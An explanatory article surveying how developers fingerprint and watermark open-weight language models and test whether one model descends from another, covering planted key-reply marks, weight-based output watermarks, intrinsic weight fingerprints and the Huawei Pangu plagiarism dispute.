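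Researchers fitted 24,576 identifying keys into the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 without a significant loss of quality, whereas an earlier scheme with sensible questions began to do serious damage after 256. When they fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, 77% of 1,024 planted keys survived, as did over 60% of 8,192. They didn't test survival with more than 8,192 keys, so it's less clear how many of the full 24,576 would remain.

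Plausible replies are also easier to match by accident. Because the owner picks secretly among three words, an unrelated model can match up to a third of the keys on average. With ten keys, even if the test requires a perfect score, the formula that Nasery and colleagues give guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 140 in a million. With 200 keys and a requirement of 100 matches, it guarantees a rate below 15 in a million. A fine-tuned descendant that had kept 60% of the keys would match about 120 and pass. A stock of 8,192 keys would last for about 40 such tests.

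The large supply of keys also lets a developer give each partner a copy with a different set, and identify a leaked copy through prompts alone. Partners who compare their copies might try to hide which keys they have, so Nasery and colleagues assign each key to a random selection of copies. In simulations with 2,048 copies and groups of three partners working together, they could almost always identify at least one member of the group if they used more than 2,048 keys in total, or about 500 per copy.

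Other researchers found the scheme much less durable. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three marked chat models in six ways each, including on Alpaca, and the test failed to detect the mark in 17 of the 18 cases. They recorded whether enough keys survived to pass a threshold, while Nasery and colleagues counted the surviving keys in a base model. A model can therefore keep many keys and still fail the test, but a survival rate of 77% should have passed any sensible threshold, so the models or training settings probably mattered too. Russinovich and colleagues found that the scheme's success rate fell from 100% to below 10% when the system prompt required a particular style. A different setting restored the rate to about 90%, but the marked model then no longer followed system prompts reliably.

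### Marking replies in one language

Gloaguen and colleagues replace the list of secret questions with a whole subject area or language, which is French in their main experiments. They train the model to slightly favour certain words in its replies to French prompts, in a pattern that only someone with the secret key can detect. They also train it to behave like the original model on other prompts. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it 1,000 ordinary French questions and counts the favoured words across all the replies.

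Even a faint preference is detectable in a large amount of text. Suppose that half of all words are on the favoured list and the replies total 200,000 words. An unmarked model will use favoured words 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points. If the suspect model uses them 51% of the time, its rate is about nine standard deviations above chance. Because the test pools all the replies, it can still work after fine-tuning has weakened the pattern a good deal.

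Gloaguen and colleagues tested the mark under 25 common deployment conditions, including quantization to 4 bits, pruning of half the weights and fine-tuning on three datasets, and under five more that they designed to defeat it. They detected the mark every time in all three models, even after further training on French conversations. A test costs roughly 20 cents in usage fees. When they asked a language model to pick out suspicious prompts, it easily flagged the random strings of an older scheme but none of the French questions.

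These are the best survival results among the schemes that work through prompts, though they come from the inventors' own tests on models with at most eight billion weights. The marked models scored about as well on a French benchmark as they did before marking, but some French-speaking users may still get worse answers. The mark also depends on keeping the chosen area secret. A tester might get little French text from a product restricted to English-language insurance claims.

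In a 2026 survey of the field, Liu and colleagues conclude that existing methods often fail under routine fine-tuning or compression. There is less evidence about merging. Luan and colleagues expect it to disrupt their reordered weights but did not measure this, and they cite earlier experiments in which merging defeated other marks. The outcome probably depends on whether the other model carries the same mark. Merging with an unmarked model would dilute Northfield's mark, but our engineer merged two descendants of Larch, which might both carry it.

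### False claims of ownership

A mark is useful evidence only if a dishonest company can't produce similar evidence about someone else's model. Such a company could send Larch thousands of questions, record the answers, and later present some of the questions and answers as secret pairs it had planted. Chain & Hash makes this harder because the company can't choose which replies count as correct. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing all ten replies correctly is at most 1 in 256¹⁰.

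However, the paper's own test requires only two. At that threshold, about 45 in a million sets of questions pass on an unrelated model by chance, and a rival with time to search could find such a set.

A dated commitment prevents such a search. Before releasing Larch, Northfield combines its questions, its list of replies, a random string and the checksum of the weights, and publishes a hash of the result with a reliable date. The hash doesn't reveal the questions. In a dispute, Northfield discloses them, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Northfield chose them before the release. A rival who first saw Larch after its release can't produce a commitment that early based on its answers.

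The rival could instead train its own mark into a copy of Larch, publish the copy as Alder, and claim to have made the original. If ClaimDesk 2 descends from Alder, it may contain both marks. Russinovich and colleagues settle such cases by checking which marks are in the earliest public version. Northfield can show its mark in Alder, but Larch, which Northfield published first, doesn't contain the rival's mark. This works only if someone has kept a reliably dated copy of the early version.

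A trusted registry could hold both the keys and the dates. Developers would deposit their questions before release, and the registry would run the tests and publish only the result, so the questions would stay out of public view. It could also limit each developer to a few sets per model, which would stop a rival from depositing 22,000 sets in advance and waiting for one to match. The operator of a tested service would still see the questions, and everyone would have to trust the registry to keep the rest secret. Russinovich and colleagues present their hash as a way to do without such a third party.

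Gloaguen and colleagues doubt that a mark alone would decide a legal dispute. They expect claimants to need other evidence that they trained the model, such as records of the training data, computing logs or electricity bills. A rival who had only fine-tuned Larch would struggle to produce these.

### Use by developers

Mistral's customer copy shows that at least one major developer has marked weights, but Mistral did not intend that file for the public. It is unclear whether any large developer marks the weights it releases to everyone. Microsoft researchers wrote the Chain & Hash paper and tested the method on the company's Phi-3 model, and the work on extra layers comes from Huawei. Both papers describe experiments, not marks in published models. The technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined don't mention any such technique either. Developers have a reason not to disclose marks,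 since most of them work better if operators don't know what to look for.

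## Watermarks that a released model leaves in its output

All the tests described so far require access to the suspect model, at least through prompts. But an investigator often has only a text, such as a threatening letter from a debt collector. If Larch's weights left a statistical pattern in everything the model generates, Northfield could test the letter without first finding the product that generated it. Researchers call such a pattern an output watermark.

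### Why ordinary text watermarks fail

Most text watermarks change the sampler, a short program separate from the model that picks each token according to the model's probabilities. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the sampler uses a secret key and the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list", then slightly raises the scores of those tokens before picking one. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

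Google uses a watermark of this general kind, SynthID, in its own products, where it runs the sampler itself, but people who download Larch run their own sampler. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can remove the watermark without any loss of quality by sampling from the model's original probabilities. For an open-weight model, the pattern has to come from the weights, so that any ordinary sampler reproduces it.

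A developer can build a watermark into a model's weights by distillation. The developer runs the model with a watermarking sampler and trains a second copy to imitate the resulting probabilities. The copy learns to favour the watermark's green tokens without a special sampler. Other methods edit the weights directly, which takes much less computation.

### A proof that removing the mark ruins the model

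Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, formally define what it means for such a mark to be unremovable. Their scheme changes the biases in the model's last layer, which are fixed amounts added to each token's score in every context. The developer draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε and adds it to that token's bias. These numbers are the secret key. To test a text, the developer adds up the numbers for each distinct token in it. The sum should be near zero for unrelated text and clearly positive for marked text.

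The proof defines removal as a game in which an attacker receives the marked weights and returns an altered model. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the mark and the model's quality has fallen by no more than an agreed amount. The mark is unremovable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

Christ and colleagues measure the loss of quality by how far the attacker's biases are from the original ones. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know the original biases and can only guess that they lie somewhere around the marked ones, with every direction equally likely. Some limit on the attacker's knowledge is unavoidable, because an attacker who could train an equally good model from scratch would not need Larch.

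Under these assumptions, removing the mark takes a far larger change than adding it. With n tokens in the vocabulary, marking moves the biases a distance of about ε√n. An attacker who doesn't know the direction of that move has to guess, and in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, moving in a guessed direction does little to undo the marking. Christ and colleagues prove that the attacker has to move the biases at least about εn/√(log n) to remove the mark. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is roughly 57 times as far as marking moves them, leaving out constant factors, and a change that large should ruin the model.

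The proof for detection from text alone also requires that the attacker change only the last-layer biases, and that the text contain enough different tokens and enough places where several words were plausible. At ε = 0.3 the guarantee requires about 125 different tokens, but most of the 300-token replies in the experiments had fewer than 100. The mark worked better in practice than this suggests. On OPT-1.3B, a small older model, the test found at least 80% of marked replies once ε reached 0.5.

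However, the scheme has a simpler weakness. Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so a developer would have to add them, and a user could set them back to zero. The theorem doesn't apply to these models, because an attacker knows that the original biases were all zero.

### GaussMark

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, avoid this problem by hiding the random numbers among weights that the model already has. Northfield would proceed as follows:

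1. It chooses one matrix of weights in one layer of Larch.
2. For each weight in the matrix, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ. The list of these numbers, ξ, is the key.
3. It adds the numbers to the weights and publishes the result. It keeps the key and the original weights secret.

To test a text, Northfield runs it through the original model and calculates a gradient, g. For each weight in the chosen matrix, the gradient states how much a small increase in that weight would raise the text's log-probability. If the marked model wrote the text, the text should be of a kind that the secret changes made more likely, so the gradient should point in roughly the same direction as the key. The test statistic measures this alignment:

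ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

The numerator multiplies each secret number by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the products. The denominator removes the effect of the gradient's length. For example, with three weights, σ = 0.01, ξ = (0.012, −0.009, 0.004) and g = (3, −2, 1), the numerator is 0.058 and the denominator 0.0374, so ψ is 1.55.

If the text is unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whether a person or another model wrote the text. This is because a random key has no preferred direction. Northfield can therefore read its exact false positive rate from a standard table, which few other tests of origin allow. A threshold of 2.33 gives a rate of 1%, and 4.75 gives one in a million.

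The guarantee, though, is an average over all the keys Northfield might have drawn, and Northfield uses only one. Texts of the same kind, such as insurance letters, may have similar gradients, so an unlucky key could give many of them high scores. Northfield should check its key against a large collection of human writing before releasing the model.

GaussMark works better on longer texts and on texts that the model could have worded in many ways. When few wordings are possible, there is little room for a pattern. The test doesn't need the prompt, which an investigator rarely has. Block and colleagues found almost no loss of quality on three models. For example, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights solved 61.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with the mark and 63.0% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

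The mark is also fairly weak at such gentle settings. In later tests reported in *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025), GaussMark identified 71% of 200-token news texts (roughly 150 English words) from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Training a model to be detectable

A larger σ would make the mark easier to find but the writing worse. MarkTune instead starts with a weak GaussMark and trains the model further. The model generates several continuations of each prompt, and the training program calculates ψ for each one with the original model and the key. The program uses ψ as a reward, which makes high-scoring continuations more likely. A penalty for predicting good human text badly keeps quality from falling as scores rise. The test doesn't change, so unrelated text still has the same false positive rate.

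This training raised detection to 98% for Llama 2 and 96% for Qwen3-4B. Zhao and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model assigns the text higher probability. The perplexity of Qwen's text rose from 4.92 without a watermark to 5.04 with MarkTune, compared with 5.16 for GaussMark. Without the penalty, detection reached 99% but perplexity rose to 5.88.

MarkTune also withstood moderate rewriting. The test still detected about 84% of Llama's texts and 85% of Qwen's after a program lightly paraphrased them, and results were similar after translation into French and back. Heavier paraphrasing reduced detection to about 26%. Deleting half of the words at random reduced it to 7–8%, but the deletions also ruined the text.

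### Copying a mark to fine-tuned models

Northfield may also want to release its own fine-tuned versions of Larch, such as one for mathematics. Marking these by distillation works badly. *WAPITI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a version of Llama 2 tuned for mathematics. The model's score on the school problems fell almost to zero, and the mark was still hard to detect.

Their own method marks the base model once and copies the change to its fine-tuned versions. Suppose marking Larch moves one weight from 0.0312 to 0.0314, and the same weight in the unmarked mathematics version is 0.0309. Northfield adds the difference of 0.0002 and publishes 0.0311. It does the same for every other weight, with no further training. This works because fine-tuning and marking change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so neither interferes much with the other.

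The mathematics, question-answering and chat versions of Llama 2 kept their skills after watermarking. With a green-list watermark, a random marked text from these models scored higher for the watermark than a random human text 90% to 92% of the time. The chat version of Pythia, a smaller model, reached only 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

Chen and colleagues also present WAPITI as a defence against people who fine-tune a model to remove its mark. In their test, 400 steps of training on general web text weakened the mark considerably, but the model's special skills declined as well. The decline may have more to do with the training text than with the mark, because training a mathematics model on web pages could harm its mathematics in any case. An attacker could use unmarked mathematics instead. WAPITI also doesn't help with versions that other people make, because only Northfield has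 the secret difference. Our engineer's fine-tuned model has a mark only if Larch had one and it survived her training.

### Where the marks fail

Gloaguen and colleagues studied this survival systematically. They watermarked Llama 2 in several ways, changed the watermarked models as ordinary users might, and tested 100 texts of 200 tokens from each model. The table gives the share of texts that the tests identified as watermarked at a false positive rate of 5%.

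| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Pruning half of the weights (Wanda) | 100% | not tested | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Adapter trained on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
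| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |

Quantization and pruning do little harm to the watermark because both aim to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary text weakens it by shifting the model's word frequencies back towards normal. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the best of the three tests missed the watermark in seven out of ten texts.

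The mathematics row looks better partly because the test texts were news articles, and fine-tuning weakens a mark most in the subject it covers. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on one subject or language cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% within that area, and to between 28% and 40% outside it. The mark would therefore probably be weakest in claims letters, the texts that ClaimDesk 2 writes most.

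Merging is easier to prepare for. At each training step, Scharff and colleagues temporarily merge the model with its unmarked original in a random proportion, and adjust the weights so that the merged model also shows the mark. With one common merging method, this training improved detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The training suits cases like our engineer's, where both of the merged models descend from the marked release. In the study's tests, merging two fine-tuned descendants restored some of the mark that fine-tuning had weakened.

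More training on marked text may also help the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to imitate a watermarked model on about nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the test still detected the watermark in 63% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 47% for the usual training. This much training would be expensive for a large modern model.

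### Newer schemes

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds the green lists into the layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The internal state determines which lists the model favours, and passages with similar meanings lead it to favour similar lists, so a paraphrase keeps more of the pattern. OpenStamp identified more than 99% of 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 91% of Llama 2's texts after another model had paraphrased them, compared with 55% for GaussMark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a related idea for models that split their work among many sub-networks, with the green-list preference hidden in a few secret ones.

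After ordinary instruction training, OpenStamp detected every news text from Llama 2 but only 70% of its answers to instructions, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested the same scheme on texts of only 64 tokens. The detection rate stayed between 86% and 95% after quantization to 8 bits or pruning of 30% of the weights. After 500 steps of adapter training on web text, it fell to 29% for Llama 2 and 12% for Mistral 7B.

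Too few texts from the fine-tuned models passed the fixed threshold, but most still scored higher than unmarked texts. A longer text, or several texts from the same sender, might therefore still give a clear result, though an investigator may have only a single letter.

OpenStamp's false positive rate is less certain than GaussMark's. Its test compares how probable the text is under the marked and unmarked models, and the usual result for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. Shekhar and colleagues found no false positives in 500 texts per model, but the unmarked versions of the same models wrote all of those texts. A threshold that avoids false positives on them may not do so on letters written by people. They also derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts the test could miss after a model is changed. In their experiments the limit was 100%, so it doesn't guarantee that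 the test would catch any of them.

Developers also have to apply these schemes before release. If the unmarked weights are public, people can use them instead, or subtract them from the marked ones to find the secret change. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say that OpenStamp is unsuitable for models whose original weights are already available. That includes the open-weight models in use today, unless their developers have quietly marked them.

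### What a match proves

If a text matches, the marked model or one of its derivatives probably wrote it. A distilled model could also have written it, because a model trained on marked text can pick up the pattern. The strength of the evidence depends on how many texts Northfield tests. Suppose it checks 10,000 letters, of which a fine-tuned Larch wrote 100. Assume a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 20%, which is within the range that Scharff and colleagues found for text on the subject of the fine-tuning. Northfield would then flag 20 of Larch's letters and 99 others, so about five in six matches would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss even more of Larch's letters, and a failure to match proves little at either threshold.

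Outsiders also depend on the developer to run the test, which requires the secret key and, for GaussMark and OpenStamp, the original weights. A court or regulator would have to send texts to Northfield or obtain the key and any necessary weights. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that developers offer detection as an online service.

A match doesn't identify who used the model or why, because every copy of Larch carries the same mark. If the threatening letter has a letterhead, Northfield can already tell from the letter who sent it and why, and the watermark can show which base model was used. If the letter is anonymous, Northfield learns only that someone probably used a model descended from Larch.

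## Testing descent when the weights can be read

A developer can recognise models descended from its own even if it never marked the weights, because training gives every model numerical features that fine-tuned copies tend to inherit. Researchers call these features an intrinsic fingerprint. Anyone who can read the weights of two models can compare their fingerprints, even if the models are already public.

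### Why related models have similar weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, which training adjusts in many small steps. Each layer contains thousands of units, often called neurons, and the random starting weights largely determine which function each unit ends up with. Two companies could train the same design on the same text and get equally good models, but unit 17 in one would be unrelated to unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually changes each one only slightly.

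The simplest test treats each model's weights as one long vector and calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This means multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models score about 0 because positive and negative products cancel out. *modelDNA*, which describes a free tool for checking a model's origin, reports a score of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a 4-bit copy of it, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

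Scores between these extremes are harder to interpret. Llemma is a mathematics model built on CodeLlama, a programming model that Meta had built on Llama 2. The two rounds of training together used at least 700 billion further tokens, about 500 billion of them for CodeLlama. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine similarity of 0.01 between Llemma and Llama 2, while *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.51. The two teams probably lined up the weights differently. A similarity score alone doesn't show how often unrelated models reach that score, which a court would need to know.

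### How reordering units hides a copy

An owner can also hide a model's origin by reordering its units, the same operation that lets a developer give each recipient a distinct copy. The table shows a network with two inputs, two units and two outputs, before and after its owner swaps the units. Each pair of brackets is one row of a matrix.

| | Original | Units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the units (A) | (1, 2), (2, −1) | (2, −1), (1, 2) |
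| Weights out of the units (B) | (3, 2), (6, −1) | (2, 3), (−1, 6) |
| Matrix product B × A | (7, 4), (4, 13) | (7, 4), (4, 13) |

Both versions compute the same function, so inputs of 2 and 1 give outputs of 18 and 21 in each. But a position-by-position comparison of A gives 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, as if the two networks were unrelated. Comparing B the same way also gives 0.

Reordering the units doesn't change the product B × A, because each of its entries is a sum over all the units, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The product also stays the same if the owner doubles the weights into a unit and halves the weights out of it, another disguise that leaves some kinds of network working exactly as before. An invariant comparison uses quantities like this product instead of the raw weights.

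### An independence test with exact p-values

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's units to test whether two models are related. Standard training treats all units alike, so if the two models started from separate random numbers, any order of the first model's units was as likely as any other. The basic test shuffles those units 99 times and measures the distance to the second model each time. If the models are independent, the real order has only a 1 in 100 chance of being closer than all 99 shuffles, so that result has a p-value of 0.01.

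Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles, so the main version takes a shortcut:

1. In each layer, it compares every unit of one model with every unit of the other, and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
2. It checks whether unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on, using a rank correlation.
3. It converts the correlation into a p-value and combines the p-values of all the layers.

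If a layer had only four units, the units of two unrelated models would match in perfect order by chance about once in 24 tries. Each of these layers in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so even a partial match in order is very strong evidence that the models are related. The p-values are exact as long as the first model's training treated its units alike, as standard methods do. This holds whatever data the developers used and however they trained the second model.

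Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, had p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). The test also distinguished two versions of the chatbot Vicuna that have different parents despite their shared name. It linked version 1.5 to Llama 2 but gave a p-value of 0.16 for version 1.1, too high to indicate a link. It also confirmed that Mistral's leaked model descends from Llama 2 70B.

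To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages with several tests. The smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unsurprising with that many comparisons, but anyone using the common threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly accused a developer. Real descendants give p-values so small that an investigator can use a far stricter threshold and still detect them.

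A tiny p-value shows only that two models share an ancestor. If two firms independently build on Larch, their models will fail the independence test against each other, even though neither firm copied the other.

### Tests that withstand reordering

The owner of a fine-tuned model can defeat the exact test by shuffling its units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that uses the structure of current language models, in which each unit in certain layers has two separate sets of incoming weights. The test runs both models on the same text and matches their units twice, once for each set. Shuffling moves both sets together, so the two matchings still agree if the models are related, whereas they should agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

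This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. Zhu and colleagues also replaced each of Vicuna's 32 layers, one at a time, with a layer twice as wide that they trained from scratch to imitate the original, and the test detected descent in every case. The test can also show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept.

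In August 2026, Thakur and Khoury published centred residual signatures, a method that takes less computation and doesn't require running either model. It starts from the product B × A, which in most language models roughly describes how a layer corrects the information passing through it. Training tends to give these products large diagonal entries of the same sign, even in unrelated models, so comparing the products directly would make unrelated models look slightly alike.

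The method removes this shared part by subtracting the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry. In the example above, the diagonal entries 7 and 13 average 10, so the product (7, 4), (4, 13) becomes (−3, 4), (4, 3). The method then calculates the cosine similarity between the remainders for matching layers and averages the results. A pair counts as related if it scores higher than every independently trained model in a comparison group.

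The scores perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs on both main benchmarks, which contained 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of small GPT-2 models. In the GPT-2 benchmark, the lowest-scoring descendant scored 0.855 even though 70% of its weights had been pruned, while no distilled or independent model scored above 0.004. Reordering and rescaling units did not change the small networks' scores. Thakur and Khoury also shuffled the units of fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Shuffling changed these models' scores by less than one ten-millionth but reduced their ordinary cosine similarity by more than 93%.

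They then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Two related chat models scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which had far more additional training, scored 0.336. The highest of the seven unrelated models scored 0.0004. The gap is wide, but seven unrelated models are too few to establish a small error rate. With seven, the lowest p-value the method's formula can give is 1/8, or 12.5%. Zhu and colleagues' exact test avoids this limit because it creates its own comparison group by shuffling.

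A skilled owner may still be able to hide a model's descent. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights specifically to lower the score. Lowering it to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by only 1.5%, while pushing it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. They don't know how much the same attack would increase a large language model's error. Their method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same internal width.

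### Comparing what happens inside the models

Other tests give both models the same text and compare their internal activity. Zhang and colleagues use 200 statements from a set of questions with true and false answers, and record one layer's outputs for each statement. Within each model, they calculate how similar each statement's outputs are to those of every other statement, which gives a 200-by-200 table. The score, called centred kernel alignment, is the cosine similarity of the two models' tables after subtracting averages. Reordering the units doesn't change the score, and the models can have different widths.

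Llama 2's descendants scored 0.96 on average, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Llemma scored 0.996, so the method worked after far more retraining than direct weight comparison did in the same study.

Later tests found a much smaller gap for other models. When Wang and colleagues used Mistral 7B as the reference, its descendants scored between 0.85 and 0.89, but the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B scored 0.83. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran the method on 34 models and looked for the parents of 22. The right parent ranked first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. The method is therefore good at producing a shortlist, but a threshold that works for Llama 2 could wrongly flag unrelated models as descendants of Mistral 7B.

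In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) give a model 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". They record its hidden state, the list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer, shortly before the final layer. They then pass this state through the model's own output layer and take the 20 highest-ranked words. The fingerprint of two models is the average overlap between their word lists, calculated as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists.

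Training data strongly affects this overlap, so two models can score high without common ancestry. Three pairs of models with the same training data but no shared weights had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for three pairs consisting of a base model and its fine-tuned version, and 0.22 for pairs with no known relationship.

Wu and colleagues also searched for the base models of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. The correct base ranked first among 33 candidates for one model and second for the other four. Wu and colleagues say that the method can't reliably tell an exact parent from its close relatives and that its scores alone don't prove a model's history. They recommend using it to narrow down candidates before a more specific test.

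### Checking a model without downloading it

A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes. *modelDNA* downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes, because Hugging Face lets programs request parts of a file. The tool reads the index at the start of each file, then fetches 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. A fixed formula calculates each block's position from the matrix's size and its place in the model, so the tool samples two models of the same shape at the same points. The process takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

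The tool compares the result with 37 stored base models on four measures: the sampled weights, the spread of weights in each layer, some short lists of weights that it reads in full, and each matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values, so if the singular values match but the sampled weights don't, the owner may have disguised the model.

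A statistical formula combines the four comparisons into a probability. If one comparison is impossible, the tool fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence can't make a model look like a descendant. The tool reports a match only at 90% or more and calls anything between 50% and 90% unresolved. The developers chose cautious thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant. The tool can return eight verdicts, including exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, likely merge and insufficient evidence.

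In a test on real models, the tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 descendants. It did not report a match for any of 107 unrelated pairs, though one pair reached 66%, high enough for an unresolved verdict. Even with no false positives in 107 trials, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The developers trust the rankings more than the exact probabilities because they calibrated the formula on artificial examples.

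The tool also returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It reported the difference in layer count alongside the result, but a reader who saw only "no match" could wrongly conclude that SOLAR was an original model.

### Recovering merges and family trees

Weights can also reveal the proportions of a merge. Our engineer's fine-tuned model had the weight 0.0315 at one position, the Portuguese version had 0.0305, and the merged model had 0.0311. The merged weight is 0.0006 above the Portuguese one, and the parents' weights differ by 0.0010, so her model's share is 0.0006 / 0.0010 = 60%.

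Quantization makes a single position useless. ClaimDesk 2 stores this weight as 0.030, which would imply a share of −50%. *modelDNA* therefore uses about half a million positions for each type of matrix and finds the shares that give the smallest total squared error, on the condition that they add up to 100%. For a merged weight y and parents x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, it fits

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

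where each β is one parent's share and x₀ receives the rest. Without the condition, the fit would be unstable, because two fine-tuned versions of Larch are almost identical as raw lists of weights. Subtracting one from the others leaves mainly the changes made by fine-tuning, which differ much more.

Monarch-7B is a merge of three models, in published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%. The tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, but it still labelled the case ambiguous, because a model that isn't a merge can sometimes fit a mixture about as well. The method also needs the true parents on its list of candidates. When the developers tested a descendant of Monarch-7B without listing its true parent, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent. If our engineer never published her fine-tuned model, an outsider couldn't recover the true recipe of ClaimDesk 2.

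Comparing many models can produce a family tree, though the weights don't always show which models descend from which. Suppose two fine-tuned models lie at distances of 3 and 4 from Larch. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to move weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the two models will be about 5 apart, and Larch will appear as the link between them. But the distances would be much the same if the first model had been fine-tuned into Larch and Larch into the second. Release dates usually settle the question. The published modelDNA tree has 55 models and 116 links, each with its supporting evidence. Such a tree could fill many of the gaps in the parentage that uploaders report.

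### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits part of its work among many sub-networks. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model by converting it into a mixture of experts and training it further.

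They examined the four matrices in each layer that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. For each matrix they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights vary. This gave each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

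Zhang (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice would show that Huawei reused code, but a company can use another's code to train its own weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using open-source code but said it had properly licensed and labelled all of it. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where they had posted it.

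The statistic is weak evidence for such a serious charge. It reduces billions of weights to four curves with about 48 points each, and smooth curves correlate easily. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to normal variation among models with similar training. They also say that the curves partly reflect a model's architecture. Huawei could therefore have produced similar curves by following a similar design and training recipe. The main comparison included only a dozen models, too few to show how often that happens.

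The two models also have different vocabularies. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced the affected weights with random ones.

Wang and colleagues later tested the models in more detail, using singular values of products of attention matrices, which reordering does not change. Pangu scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with a fine-tuned version of it. This strengthens the case for a connection, but Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies, scored 0.78 with each other on the same test. Wang and colleagues conclude that there may be a link and that confirming it would take further evidence.

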